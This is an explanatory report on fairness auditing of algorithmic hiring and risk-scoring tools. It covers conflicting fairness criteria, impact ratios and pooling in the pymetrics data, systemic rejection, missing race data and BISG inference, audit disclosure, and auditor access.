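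*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that common fairness criteria have deep statistical limitations and that decisions should be designed around their costs and benefits. With a calibrated risk score, this means using the same cut-off for everyone. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. Total expected cost is lowest if people are labelled high-risk when their risk exceeds 28% (1/3.6) at a ratio of 2.6, or about 6% (1/16) at a ratio of 15. This method makes the value judgment explicit but does not settle it, since a defendant facing jail might weigh the two errors very differently. A single cut-off also leaves error rates unequal between groups if their base rates differ.

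According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Babic and Johnson King (2025) argue that fairness requires caring equally about each group, and they treat a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unfairness. This standard is compatible with equal predictive value. In the hiring example, the ratio is one to one in both groups (150 to 150 and 90 to 90), despite the different base rates. COMPAS does worse by this standard. In ProPublica's data, it made 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among Black defendants, but 349 and 461 among white defendants. Its errors were thus more often too severe for Black defendants and too lenient for white defendants, a difference that unequal base rates alone did not require.

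### Are all the measures conditions of fairness?

The theorem is less troubling if some of the measures are not requirements of fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), which considers eleven criteria and concludes that only calibration may be necessary. He describes a prediction method that is plainly fair and as accurate as possible but violates every criterion except calibration.

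In the example, each person holds a coin. Room 1 has ten people whose coins land heads 90% of the time and ten whose coins land heads 10% of the time. In room 2 the figures are 60% and 40%. An algorithm uses each coin's true probability and predicts heads if it is above 50%. Both rooms have an expected base rate of 50%, but the false positive rate is 10% in room 1 and 40% in room 2. The rates differ because the coins in room 2 are harder to predict, and nobody seems to have been wronged because of the room they are in.

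In a reply summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, researchers accept that the criteria are not necessary for every automated system, but argue that Hedden's example does not apply to most systems in use today. Unlike a coin's probability, a résumé is not a complete and correct description of prospects, and a developer can often choose to collect better information about the group whose members are harder to predict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve it without unreasonably burdening others.

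Calibration is contested too. Hu (2025), also discussed in the encyclopedia, objects that unless a score is perfectly accurate, one that is calibrated for men and women, or for Black and white people, will be miscalibrated for some other group to which the same people belong. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people do not ordinarily think a lack of calibration makes hiring unfairly biased, and that algorithms should be held to the same standard.

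Smola and Smola add that passing any finite list of criteria cannot certify fairness. If the data for two groups differ at all, even with equal base rates, some further comparison will show a difference. The warning about checklists is useful, but such a difference may be no more unfair than the one between the two rooms.

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) attributes the problem to judging decision procedures in isolation and proposes a "substantive" approach instead. The philosophical debate remains open, partly because its participants often do not say what they think fairness requires, as the encyclopedia notes.

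### Base rates that may be wrong

All the measures except equal selection rates depend on recorded outcomes. COMPAS's base rates of 51% and 39% are rates of new arrests, not new crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the true difference is smaller. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found a data processing error that had raised the overall reoffending rate in ProPublica's two-year dataset from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error changed the predictive values but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates.

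Faulty labels can also make unequal treatment look equal. Suppose both groups in the hiring example had a true base rate of 50%, but managers had given poor reviews to 200 suitable people in group B. If the screener selected these 200 at the same rate as others with poor reviews, it would find only 47% of group B's truly suitable applicants, but the audit would report 70% for both groups. If the true base rates are equal, the theorem no longer implies that the measures must conflict, but an auditor who has only the reviews cannot know that the rates are equal.

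Adjusting the records may not solve the problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites Sariola and colleagues (2026), who resampled hiring data to equalise the groups' base rates. The groups then had parity on traditional measures, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they used data from an audit study. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise warns that better scores on fairness measures do not show that a system is just if the labels came from discriminatory judgments.

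### The measure that audit laws use

New York City's impact ratio and the American four-fifths rule both compare selection rates. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights also compares them in its framework for assessing profiling, according to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) by Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak of the Dutch justice ministry. They explain that comparing selection rates is popular in legal frameworks because it does not require knowing the true outcomes. Auditors of hiring tools seldom know those outcomes, since nobody observes how rejected applicants would have performed.

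However, comparing selection rates does not test whether the system selects suitable applicants. In the hiring example, a perfect screener would select 500 people from group A and 300 from group B, giving an impact ratio of 0.6, the same as the flawed screener's. An employer could raise the ratio to 1.00 by choosing 500 people from group B by lottery, but only about 150 of them would be suitable, and half of the group's suitable applicants would be rejected.

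Bargh and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a bank that screens mortgage applications. Among applicants new to the housing market, 10% would repay on time, compared with 33% of more experienced applicants. The bank passes 30% of all applicants in each group and 70% of the reliable borrowers in each, so an audit of selection rates would find no disparity. But it also passes 26% of the unreliable newcomers and only 10% of the unreliable experienced applicants. They prove that when groups repay at different rates, a system can have equal selection rates and equal error rates (for rejecting reliable borrowers and for passing unreliable ones) only if it passes reliable and unreliable borrowers at the same rate, as a lottery would.

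They recommend checking whether base rates differ between groups before relying on equal selection rates. A bank can observe repayment only among people it lends to, so this check may require it to approve some applicants it would normally reject.

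## How do pooling and the choice of comparison change the result?

An auditor who compares selection rates must also decide which applications to count together. Suppose a screener handles two jobs, each with 100 White and 100 Black applicants.

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71 (White) |
| Job B | 70 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.64 (Black) |
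| Both jobs pooled | 120 of 200 | 115 of 200 | 0.96 (Black) |

Pooling means adding the applications together before calculating the rates. Here the two jobs have large gaps that favour opposite groups, so pooling almost cancels them out. The gap is statistically significant in job A (z = 2.9) and job B (z = 3.6), but not in the pooled data (z = 0.5). A Black applicant rejected for job B does not benefit from Black applicants' higher pass rate for job A.

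Pooling can also create a gap. Suppose job C accepts 80% of its applicants and job D accepts 20%, whatever their race. If 80 of 100 White applicants choose job C and 80 of 100 Black applicants choose job D, the pooled rates are 68% and 32%. The ratio is 0.47, although neither job has any disparity. An auditor can avoid this error by averaging the gaps within each job, which gives zero for jobs C and D. But for jobs A and B the average is only 2.5 percentage points, because the opposite gaps still offset each other, so the auditor has to look at each job separately to find them.

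### What pooling hid in the pymetrics data

Bommasani and colleagues used the 4.2 million applications in the pymetrics data to show how much pooling matters. With all applications pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.525/0.583 = 0.90, well above 0.8. The vendor's researchers had published similar results. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, told HR Dive, a human resources news site, that she had expected the company's algorithms to be an example of best practice.

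The researchers then tested each position that had at least 30 applicants of known race. After correction for multiple testing, 82 positions (10.6%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and 47 (5.3%) showed it against Asian applicants.

Black applicants submitted 25.87% of their applications to the 82 positions, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the study's authors, mistakenly gives the first figure, rounded to 26%, as a share of Black applicants. Neither figure is the share who lost an opportunity because of a disparity, since the models recommended many of these applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions as often as the most recommended group, 11,513 more of their applications would have advanced, or 7.45%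 of all those they submitted.

Stanford HAI illustrates the effect of pooling with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. These differences can cancel out when the jobs are pooled. Cancelling is probably not the whole explanation, because only four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants after correction. Many positions with small gaps also diluted the large gaps. Even grouping positions by occupation hid disparities. In management, for example, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, yet 9 of the 34 positions showed adverse impact before correction.

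Bommasani and colleagues recommend testing by position because the 1978 guidelines assess each job separately. But a vendor looking for a faulty model could instead group the positions that share it, and an employer with few applicants per job may need to pool similar jobs to learn anything. New York City's rules allow vendors to pool data from several employers, which can produce a reassuring ratio with little information about an individual employer's own jobs.

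The study had race data for only about 40% of applications. The researchers expect that this led them to undercount the people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from those who do not. The data ends in 2022 and comes from game-based tests, so the results may not apply to screeners built on language models. The applicants also came from many countries, and for them the American four-fifths rule is only a benchmark.

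The researchers also assumed a cut-off of 0.5, the vendor's usual practice, but some clients sorted applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend", or into five tiers. An employer that interviewed only the top tier could have had a very different impact ratio. The data also did not show how well any applicant would have done the job. Bana advises employers to check whom their algorithm rejects for each position and, ideally, to let a random subset of applicants past the screener to see how they fare.

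### Rejection by every employer

Many employers buy screening tools from the same few vendors. Bommasani and colleagues call this algorithmic monoculture and tested whether it leads to systemic rejection, in which the models reject all of a person's applications. This happened to 10% of people who applied for four positions and 4% of those who applied for ten.

Some people would be unlucky everywhere even if the decisions were unrelated, so the researchers compared these rates with a baseline of independence. To calculate it, they combined the rejection rates of the positions to which people applied. For example, if four positions each reject 40% of applicants independently, the share rejected by all four is:

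0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 2.6%

If all four used the same model and cut-off, the share would be 40%. In the pymetrics data, systemic rejection exceeded the baseline for every number of applications. This finding excludes the 84% of applicants who applied only once. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 20 people.

In some cases the cause was a shared model, since 42 models were used for positions at more than one company. But few applicants were scored by the same model at two employers. More often, different models gave similar weight to the same game results, which pymetrics stored for each person and reused for up to 330 days.

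An auditor who examines one employer cannot detect systemic rejection. Suppose two employers receive applications from the same 100 people and each rejects 40. If their decisions are unrelated, about 16 people are rejected by both, but if they reject the same people, 40 are. Each employer's records, including its selection rates and impact ratios, could be identical in the two cases. To tell them apart, the auditor has to link each person's applications across employers, which the researchers could do because pymetrics gave each applicant a single identifier.

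Bommasani and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the baseline accurately predicted systemic rejection. They take this as a sign that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to screening by a single vendor. However, the experimenters designed the résumés to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and weak applicants would tend to fail everywhere even if each employer judged them separately. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the excess comes from sharing a vendor.

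A simulation estimated how many applications people would need to make to avoid being rejected everywhere. The researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 models, and obtained results for 939 people. Each person received recommendations from at least 52 models. When the simulated applicants applied only to models that shared applicants with the ones they had actually faced, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by every model they applied to below 0.1%. They would have needed 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

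### Is sharing an algorithm the problem?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that systemic exclusion is not a good reason to object to shared algorithms. They first argue that sharing an algorithm changes who is left without a job but not how many people are, because that depends on the number of jobs. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one, whether the employers share a ranking or each make their own. Someone the first employer ranks second may be the best remaining candidate for the next.

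This argument assumes that employers rank applicants and fill a fixed number of jobs. The pymetrics models used a cut-off instead, so similar models did reduce the number of people whom at least one recruiter considered. Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing screening usually does little for someone who does not get the job.

Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the pymetrics study, has argued elsewhere that people whom a shared system excludes could reasonably reject it if an alternative with few drawbacks, such as some randomisation, would give them a chance. Hedden and Raghavan answer that applicants had a chance before the algorithm screened them out, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance when the season began. They also doubt that fairness requires a lottery when some candidates are better qualified than others.

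A shared algorithm could also exclude a whole racial group, since one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than 90 are to all be biased against the same one. But when employers use different algorithms, a person can be left without a job even if every employer ranks him or her second. Whether sharing an algorithm raises the risk to groups depends on the algorithms available. If every one puts some group at the bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group will be excluded. If none does, sharing one prevents this, whereas a mixture could still leave a whole group without jobs.

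Hedden and Raghavan also reject the claim that the same people would remain jobless year after year, because a decent algorithm would consider new experience and qualifications. Their argument is less reassuring for someone whose stored game results count against every application for 330 days.

They take objections about information more seriously. Employers that judge applicants separately can collectively draw on more evidence, and one may discover good candidates whom the others overlook. In their simulations, a single algorithm that averaged all the employers' estimates did better still, but it is unclear whether anyone could build one in practice. They also think a shared algorithm could help auditors, because discrimination may be easier to detect when all the results come from one ranking. None of these arguments affects the finding of adverse impact in particular positions, because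 that finding does not depend on whether employers share a vendor.

### The reference group

The impact ratio normally uses the group with the highest selection rate as the reference. Suppose an employer selects 60% of Asian applicants, 50% of White applicants and 44% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.73 with Asian applicants as the reference group, but 0.88 with White applicants.

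Dividing people into more groups also changes the highest selection rate, which each group's rate is compared with. In the pymetrics data, the average ratio across positions was 0.84 for Black applicants. Dividing the racial groups by sex lowered it to 0.81 for Black men and 0.80 for Black women, although the pooled selection rates for both were close to the rate for all Black applicants. The highest rate in each position tends to rise when there are more and smaller groups, partly by chance. Yet the share of positions showing adverse impact also fell, from 10.6% to 9.7% for Black men and 8.5% for Black women, probably because statistical significance is harder to reach with fewer people.

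Some auditors instead compare outcomes with a model of what a fair system would produce. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) tests this approach on cities in which the system was fair but outcomes clustered geographically for harmless reasons. When the analyst assumed that outcomes depended only on merit, the audit wrongly judged 15.9% of the fair cities unfair, compared with 5.3% under the correct assumption. Allowing for geographical clustering reduced false alarms, but allowing for too much hid real unfairness. One version of the model detected 46.6% of unfair cities, while a more flexible one detected only 14.6%.

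### The dates and the stage of hiring

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose staff search a commercial platform for candidates and send shortlists to employers. The data covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022. Over that period, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points to less than 1.3, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Assuming the agency considered equal numbers of men and women, the impact ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. An auditor would have found adverse impact in 2017 but not in 2022, although there was no record of a deliberate correction.

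The cause is unclear, though greater competition for jobs may have contributed. Galdón-Clavell, whose company sells audits, recommends continuous monitoring in addition to periodic audits. Shorter periods reveal such changes sooner, but they contain fewer applicants, so chance affects each result more.

The Barcelona results also varied by stage. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men, a ratio of 0.76. For part-time jobs, it shortlisted women at a slightly higher rate than men. The data did not include qualifications or work experience, so we cannot tell from it whether equally qualified men and women had different chances.

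Some stages left no evidence to test. The platform let staff filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters they used or whom the searches excluded. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force but were absent from the data. Perhaps they never registered, or perhaps searches or data cleaning removed them. Either way, a table of selection rates would not have included them.

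Small gaps at several stages can also compound. If women pass each of three stages at 90% of the men's rate, the impact ratio is 0.90 at every stage but 0.73 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) for the whole process. The 1978 guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations call for checking the total selection process for a job first, then its components if the total shows adverse impact. But an auditor who checks only the total can miss a gap at one stage that a later stage offsets.

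### What to decide before looking at the data

These choices allow an auditor, or the client paying for the audit, to search for a favourable result. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites research in which choices about design and evaluation gave a single model very different fairness scores. The usual safeguard is to make the choices in advance. The protocol in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) requires auditors to fix every design choice, including the fairness criterion, the protected trait and the outcome, before examining the data. Otherwise, the stated limit on false alarms no longer holds.

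The auditor should also decide in advance how large a disparity to tolerate and which mistake to guard against. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes certifying a violation, where the priority is to avoid false accusations, from screening for problems, where the priority is to avoid missing any. In the earlier example, 300 of 600 men and 38 of 100 women passed. The impact ratio was 0.76, but its 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.58 to 0.99. An auditor who certifies a violation only if the whole interval is below 0.8 would not certify one, and an auditor who clears an employer only if the whole interval is above 0.8 would not clear this one. The data is good evidence that the pass rates differ, but it does not settle whether the true ratio is below 0.8.

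A written plan for the résumé screener might commit the auditor to testing every position with at least 30 applicants of known race, using the employer's actual cut-off and data from the last full calendar year. It would also specify the reference group, the stages to test, the tolerance and the correction for multiple testing. The auditor would have to report every result. The auditor could still investigate an unexpected pattern, but would need to label it as exploratory and confirm it with new data.

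The audit plan should give a reason for each choice, because a planned choice can still be a poor one. For example, an auditor could commit in advance to pooling all of a vendor's clients.

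## What can be concluded when people's race or sex is unknown?

An auditor can directly compare racial groups only among applicants whose race is known. In the pymetrics study, this limit excluded most of the applications.

### Why the data is missing

Application forms often make questions about race and sex optional, and many people skip them. Some employers never ask. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have answered its voluntary survey on race and other traits. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that 83% of the bias audits published under New York City's law lacked the race or sex of some applicants.

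Law or policy may also forbid asking people their race or sex. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, explain that American lenders must record race for mortgages but generally may not ask about it for other credit. The ban makes it harder for lenders to discriminate, but also harder for anyone to detect discrimination. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) describes the policy of race-blindness in France and many other European countries, which do not collect racial statistics. EU law generally restricts the use of sensitive data but permits some use of it to detect bias.

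### The range of possible results

Suppose 100 applicants say they are Black and the screener selects 40 of them. The most selected group has a selection rate of 50%, so the reported impact ratio is 0.80. Another 50 applicants did not state their race.

Let n be the number of identified applicants in a group, s the number of them selected, and x the number of unidentified applicants. If k of the unidentified people belong to the group and the screener selected j of those k, the group's true selection rate is (s + j) / (n + k). This is lowest if all x people belong to the group and the screener rejected them all. It is highest if they all belong to the group and the screener selected them all. So:

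s / (n + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

In the example, the rate for Black applicants could be from 40/150 (26.7%) to 90/150 (60%). Dividing by the top rate of 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2. A ratio above 1 would mean that Black applicants had the highest rate and should be the reference group.

Gerchick and colleagues used this formula on New York's published audits. The formula holds the other groups' rates fixed, which can make the range too narrow when the reference group is small. If the reference group's 50% rate came from only 20 applicants, the unidentified people might include 20 selected members of that group and 30 rejected Black applicants. The rates would then be 30/40 for the reference group and 40/130 for Black applicants, and the ratio would be 0.41.

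For small groups, the range of possible selection rates can be too wide to be useful. If a screener selects two of the four applicants known to be Native Hawaiian women, and the race and sex of ten other applicants are unknown, the true selection rate for Native Hawaiian women could be anywhere from 14% to 86%.

### What narrows the range

An employer that does not know the race of the 50 applicants still knows how many of them it selected. If it selected 20, the lowest possible selection rate for Black applicants is 40/130, which assumes that all 30 rejected applicants and none of the selected ones are Black. The highest is 60/120, which assumes the reverse. With the top rate still at 50%, the impact ratio is between 0.62 and 1.00. Calculating this range requires no assumption about anyone's actual race. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report the selection rate of unidentified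 applicants, which New York City does not require.

An auditor can narrow the range further by assuming that the unidentified applicants have the same racial mix as the others. If 20% of identified applicants are Black, about 10 of the 50 unidentified applicants would be too, and the ratio would be between 0.73 and 0.91. To return to the single figure of 0.80, the auditor must also assume that those 10 passed at the same rate as the Black applicants who answered. Anyone who leaves out the unidentified applicants makes this last assumption.

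The assumption is plausible if the data went missing by accident, such as when a software fault deleted some answers at random. It is much less plausible when people choose whether to answer. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on fairness monitoring in hiring, calls completely random missingness "nearly impossible" in that case.

A weaker assumption is that whether applicants state their race depends on something the employer has recorded, such as education, but not on race among people with the same education. The auditor can then calculate results within each level of education and weight them to match the whole applicant pool. This fails if members of a minority are less willing to answer at every level of education. The employer's records cannot show whether that is so, but a follow-up survey of people who did not answer might. LinkedIn tried a similar correction, which got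 the direction of the bias right, but rejected the method because the size was hard to estimate.

### Inferring race from a name and address

Another approach is to estimate each person's race. The most common American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two kinds of census data using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is:

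P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / (the sum of the same product over all groups)

The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the share of people with the surname who belong to each group, P(r | s).
2. Multiply it by the share of that group's national population who live in the area, P(g | r).
3. Divide each product by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

For example, suppose 70% of people with an applicant's surname are White and 30% are Black, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 White Americans and 4 in 10,000 Black Americans. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures for each group gives 0.00007 for White and 0.00012 for Black. The probability that the applicant is Black therefore rises from 30%, based on surname alone, to 0.00012/0.00019, or 63%. In a real example from LinkedIn's *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias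 Measurement in the U.S* (2024), a person named Diaz in the ZIP code 90403 has an 81% probability of being Hispanic and a 13% probability of being White.

The method assumes that, within a racial group, a person's surname gives no information about where that person lives. This is not quite true, because relatives often share a surname and live near each other, and the census category "Asian" combines peoples with different surnames who tend to live in different places. The census also publishes surname tables only for names that appear at least 100 times, and according to *ℓBISG* (2026), people with rarer names get an estimate based on address alone. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues write in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) that the tables omit many minority surnames and that the census often undercounts minorities, so the errors are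 strongly correlated with race.

### How wrong guesses change the measured disparity

Xin and colleagues tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. They labelled each voter with the most probable group, and 81% of the labels were correct. But they labelled only 280,480 of the 433,825 Black voters (65%) as Black, and 32% as White. They report an accuracy of 73.9% for Black voters, but this is the share of voters labelled Black who had reported that they were Black.

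Wrong labels mix the groups, which tends to shrink the measured gap between them. Suppose a screener selects 500 of 1,000 White applicants and 180 of 500 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.72. The auditor's labels put 150 Black applicants in the White group and 100 White applicants in the Black group. If the mislabelled people were selected at the same rates as the rest of their true groups, the apparent rates would be 48.0% and 39.1%. The ratio would be 0.81, and the screener would appear to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

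However, the measured gap can grow if the mislabelled people aren't typical of their groups. Xin and colleagues matched voters to average car insurance prices for their ZIP code, age and sex. Based on reported race, the average price was $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters. If the mislabelled people had been typical of their groups, the inferred labels would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but they increased it to $3.42. For Hispanic voters, the gap fell from $3.55 to $3.32. One likely reason for the inflated gap is that the labels and the prices both depend on address. Labelling errors varied with the racial makeup of the ZIP code, and they remained correlated with prices after the researchers accounted for that makeup and for local income, poverty and unemployment. A résumé screener that ignores addresses might not produce the same inflation, but an auditor can't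 assume that the true disparity is always larger than the measured one.

An auditor can also count each person fractionally, for example as 0.63 of a Black applicant and 0.37 of a White one, instead of assigning them a single race. The resulting estimates can be badly wrong. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) used this method to estimate how much more often Black voters than White voters in North Carolina register as Democrats. The estimate was 24.1 percentage points, but the true gap was 54.6.

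A small example shows why. In one neighbourhood, 80% of applicants with a certain surname are Black and 20% are White. For a second surname, equally common, the shares are reversed. The screener passes 30% of Black applicants and 50% of White applicants, whatever their surname, so 34% of people with the first surname pass and 46% of those with the second. The fractional method calculates these rates:

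Black applicants: 0.8 × 34% + 0.2 × 46% = 36.4%

White applicants: 0.2 × 34% + 0.8 × 46% = 43.6%

The impact ratio appears to be 0.83, but it is really 0.60. The method gives everyone with the same surname and address the same average outcome, so it misses any racial difference among them. For two groups and a large sample, the error in a group's estimated rate is:

error = −(average covariance between passing and group membership, among people with the same surname and address) / (the group's share of applicants)

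For Black applicants here, this is 0.032/0.5, or 6.4 percentage points too high.

McCartan and colleagues correct the error by working backwards from the surnames. If b and w are the unknown pass rates for Black and White applicants, the two surnames give two equations:

0.8b + 0.2w = 0.34

0.2b + 0.8w = 0.46

The solution is b = 0.30 and w = 0.50, the true rates. The real method fits a statistical model to many surnames and areas. For the North Carolina voters, it estimated a gap of 48.5 points, much closer to 54.6.

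The correction requires that surnames have no effect on the outcome among people of the same race and area. This assumption is reasonable if the screener never receives names. It fails if the screener gives lower scores to Black-sounding names, which may be the very bias the auditor is looking for. The fractional method instead requires that the decision depend only on information the auditor used to estimate race. A screener that also uses degrees and work history would not meet this requirement unless the auditor included them in the estimate too.

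In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) instead calculate the full range of disparities consistent with the data, like the range for unidentified applicants. The range was quite wide in a lending example that used location and income to infer race.

Regulators differ over whether to accept inferred race. American authorities have relied on it in car-lending cases since 2013, amid strong criticism, but the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection does not allow it in the city's bias audits. Xin and colleagues recommend treating results based on inferred race as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination. That seems right for results from a single method, since the same data can give a gap of 24 or 48 points depending on the assumption.

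### What an audit should disclose

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) examines audits that compare several ways of making a model fairer and recommend one. The experiment used four prediction tasks, including income and employment, with data from the American Community Survey, a large census survey. Each audit compared an ordinary model with four methods for reducing disparities. Tomar hid some people's race and sex, leaving between 0% and 80% of this data visible. In some runs, a larger share of the data stayed visible for the largest group than for the others.

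In 22,400 comparisons with audits that had complete data, the recommendation changed 37.3% of the time. But rerunning a complete audit with different random choices changed it 53.8% of the time. With no race or sex data, the recommendation changed 60.2% of the time, or 43.7% when Tomar counted methods with identical predictions as one. Without a rerun for comparison, a reader could easily mistake the effect of random choices for the effect of missing data.

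This does not mean missing data is harmless. The reruns also drew different samples of people, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. More importantly, Tomar hid race and sex only while building and adjusting the models, and used the complete data to measure disparities and choose a method. A real auditor usually lacks this data even for measurement.

Tomar proposes that audits disclose nine things, which fall under three questions.

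| Question | What the auditor should report |
|---|---|
| What did the audit compare? | Every method considered; the rule for choosing one; which methods gave identical predictions |
| How much weight can the result bear? | How often a rerun with complete data changes it; how much race and sex data was available; whether some groups lost more data than others |
| Who bears the cost? | Gaps for combinations of traits; accuracy for the worst-served group, alongside overall accuracy; which group that is and how often it changes |

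The last row matters because a system can get worse even as the gap narrows. In the experiment, setting separate cut-offs to equalise error rates lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the worst-served combination of race and sex.

Some of these items do not apply to an audit of one finished screener. For the earlier example, a useful report would state that 20 of the 50 unidentified applicants passed, and that the ratio of 0.80 could be anywhere from 0.62 to 1.00 if the top rate is correct. Tomar has not yet tested the standard with the regulators and buyers who would read such reports.

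### Privacy and who holds the data

Asking everyone for their race and sex would avoid much of this uncertainty, but holding the answers creates risks. Osoba and colleagues warn that someone could identify individuals from published totals or reuse the data to discriminate, and that the company could face legal exposure and lose users' trust. These risks grow with the amount of data and the time a company keeps it, and they are greatest for the people the audit is supposed to protect. Job applicants have a particular reason to worry, because the organisation asking about their race is also deciding whether to hire them. But a company with no information about race cannot find or fix a racial disparity.

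Inferring race avoids having to ask people about it, but it can assign a race to someone who declined to state one. LinkedIn therefore never assigns a member to a single category. It estimates the probability that a member belongs to each category and uses those probabilities only to calculate totals. The title of *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* makes a similar distinction between predicting a person's gender and estimating gender for measurement.

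A trusted third party could hold the data instead. The employer would send it the screener's results, and the third party would match them to applicants' answers and return only the rates for each group. *Access Denied* suggests that regulators or non-profit organisations could do this. Applicants might answer more freely if the employer never saw their answers, but *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns that the arrangement still needs a high response rate. It also notes that the employer cannot check the data for errors, and that a third party with weak security adds a new risk.

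An auditor that keeps sensitive records for future audits may also attract hackers. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes that auditors generate artificial records with similar statistical patterns and then discard the real ones. Later audits would depend on how well the artificial records match real people, which is hard to check once the originals are gone.

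LinkedIn uses encryption to keep data on members' race separate from the results of the system under test. One team holds the race probabilities, which come from surnames, addresses and the voluntary survey, and a product team holds the results. Both teams encrypt members' identities so that they can match records without seeing whose they are. The product team also encrypts its results in a form that allows addition. The first team weights these encrypted results by the race probabilities and adds them up, and the product team decrypts only the totals. LinkedIn also randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers beforehand, so that nobody can be certain of any one person's answer.

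The value of such protection depends on the data. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) questions why Meta protects its own inferred race data, since anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can make the same guess. The objection is weaker for LinkedIn, whose data includes real survey answers.

LinkedIn's tests of two ranking systems found no statistically significant disparity. But encryption does not correct errors in the inferred race data. One test also grouped Black, Hispanic and Native American members together, which could hide differences between them. The company had to exclude residents of some states because of local privacy laws. In the other test, the people included seemed to differ from the system's full user base. Both teams work for LinkedIn, so outsiders still have to trust the company's account of the results.

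## What can an auditor test, and how much access and independence does that take?

An auditor can learn a good deal about a résumé screener just by submitting applications and reading the results. Cen and Alur call this black-box access and compare it to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts. The auditor can test the finished system with applications that no real person has sent, even before an employer starts using it, and the vendor does not have to reveal its code or data. This access is enough for a paired test. However, invented applications cannot show how many real applicants a fault affects.

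To find that out, the auditor needs records of real use that show whom the screener selected. With data on race and sex as well, the auditor can calculate selection rates and impact ratios. But the auditor can't run experiments with records alone. If women with gaps in employment rarely passed, the records don't show whether the same women would have passed without the gaps.

Access to the model, its training data and its design documents can help an auditor explain a disparity. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's news feed, whose ranking formula around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An earlier audit of the formula might have led the company to justify the weighting or drop it. An auditor of the résumé screener might discover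 that it was trained to predict a manager's rating, or might retrain it without one feature to see whether the disparity shrinks.

| Access | Typical test | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting inputs and reading outputs | Paired test | The system treats certain like cases differently | How many real applicants this affects, and why |
| Records of real use | Selection rates by group | The system selected one group less often | What caused the gap |
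| Model, training data and design documents | Inspection and retraining | Why a gap arose, and whether an alternative would reduce it | How the system performed on real applicants, without records of use |

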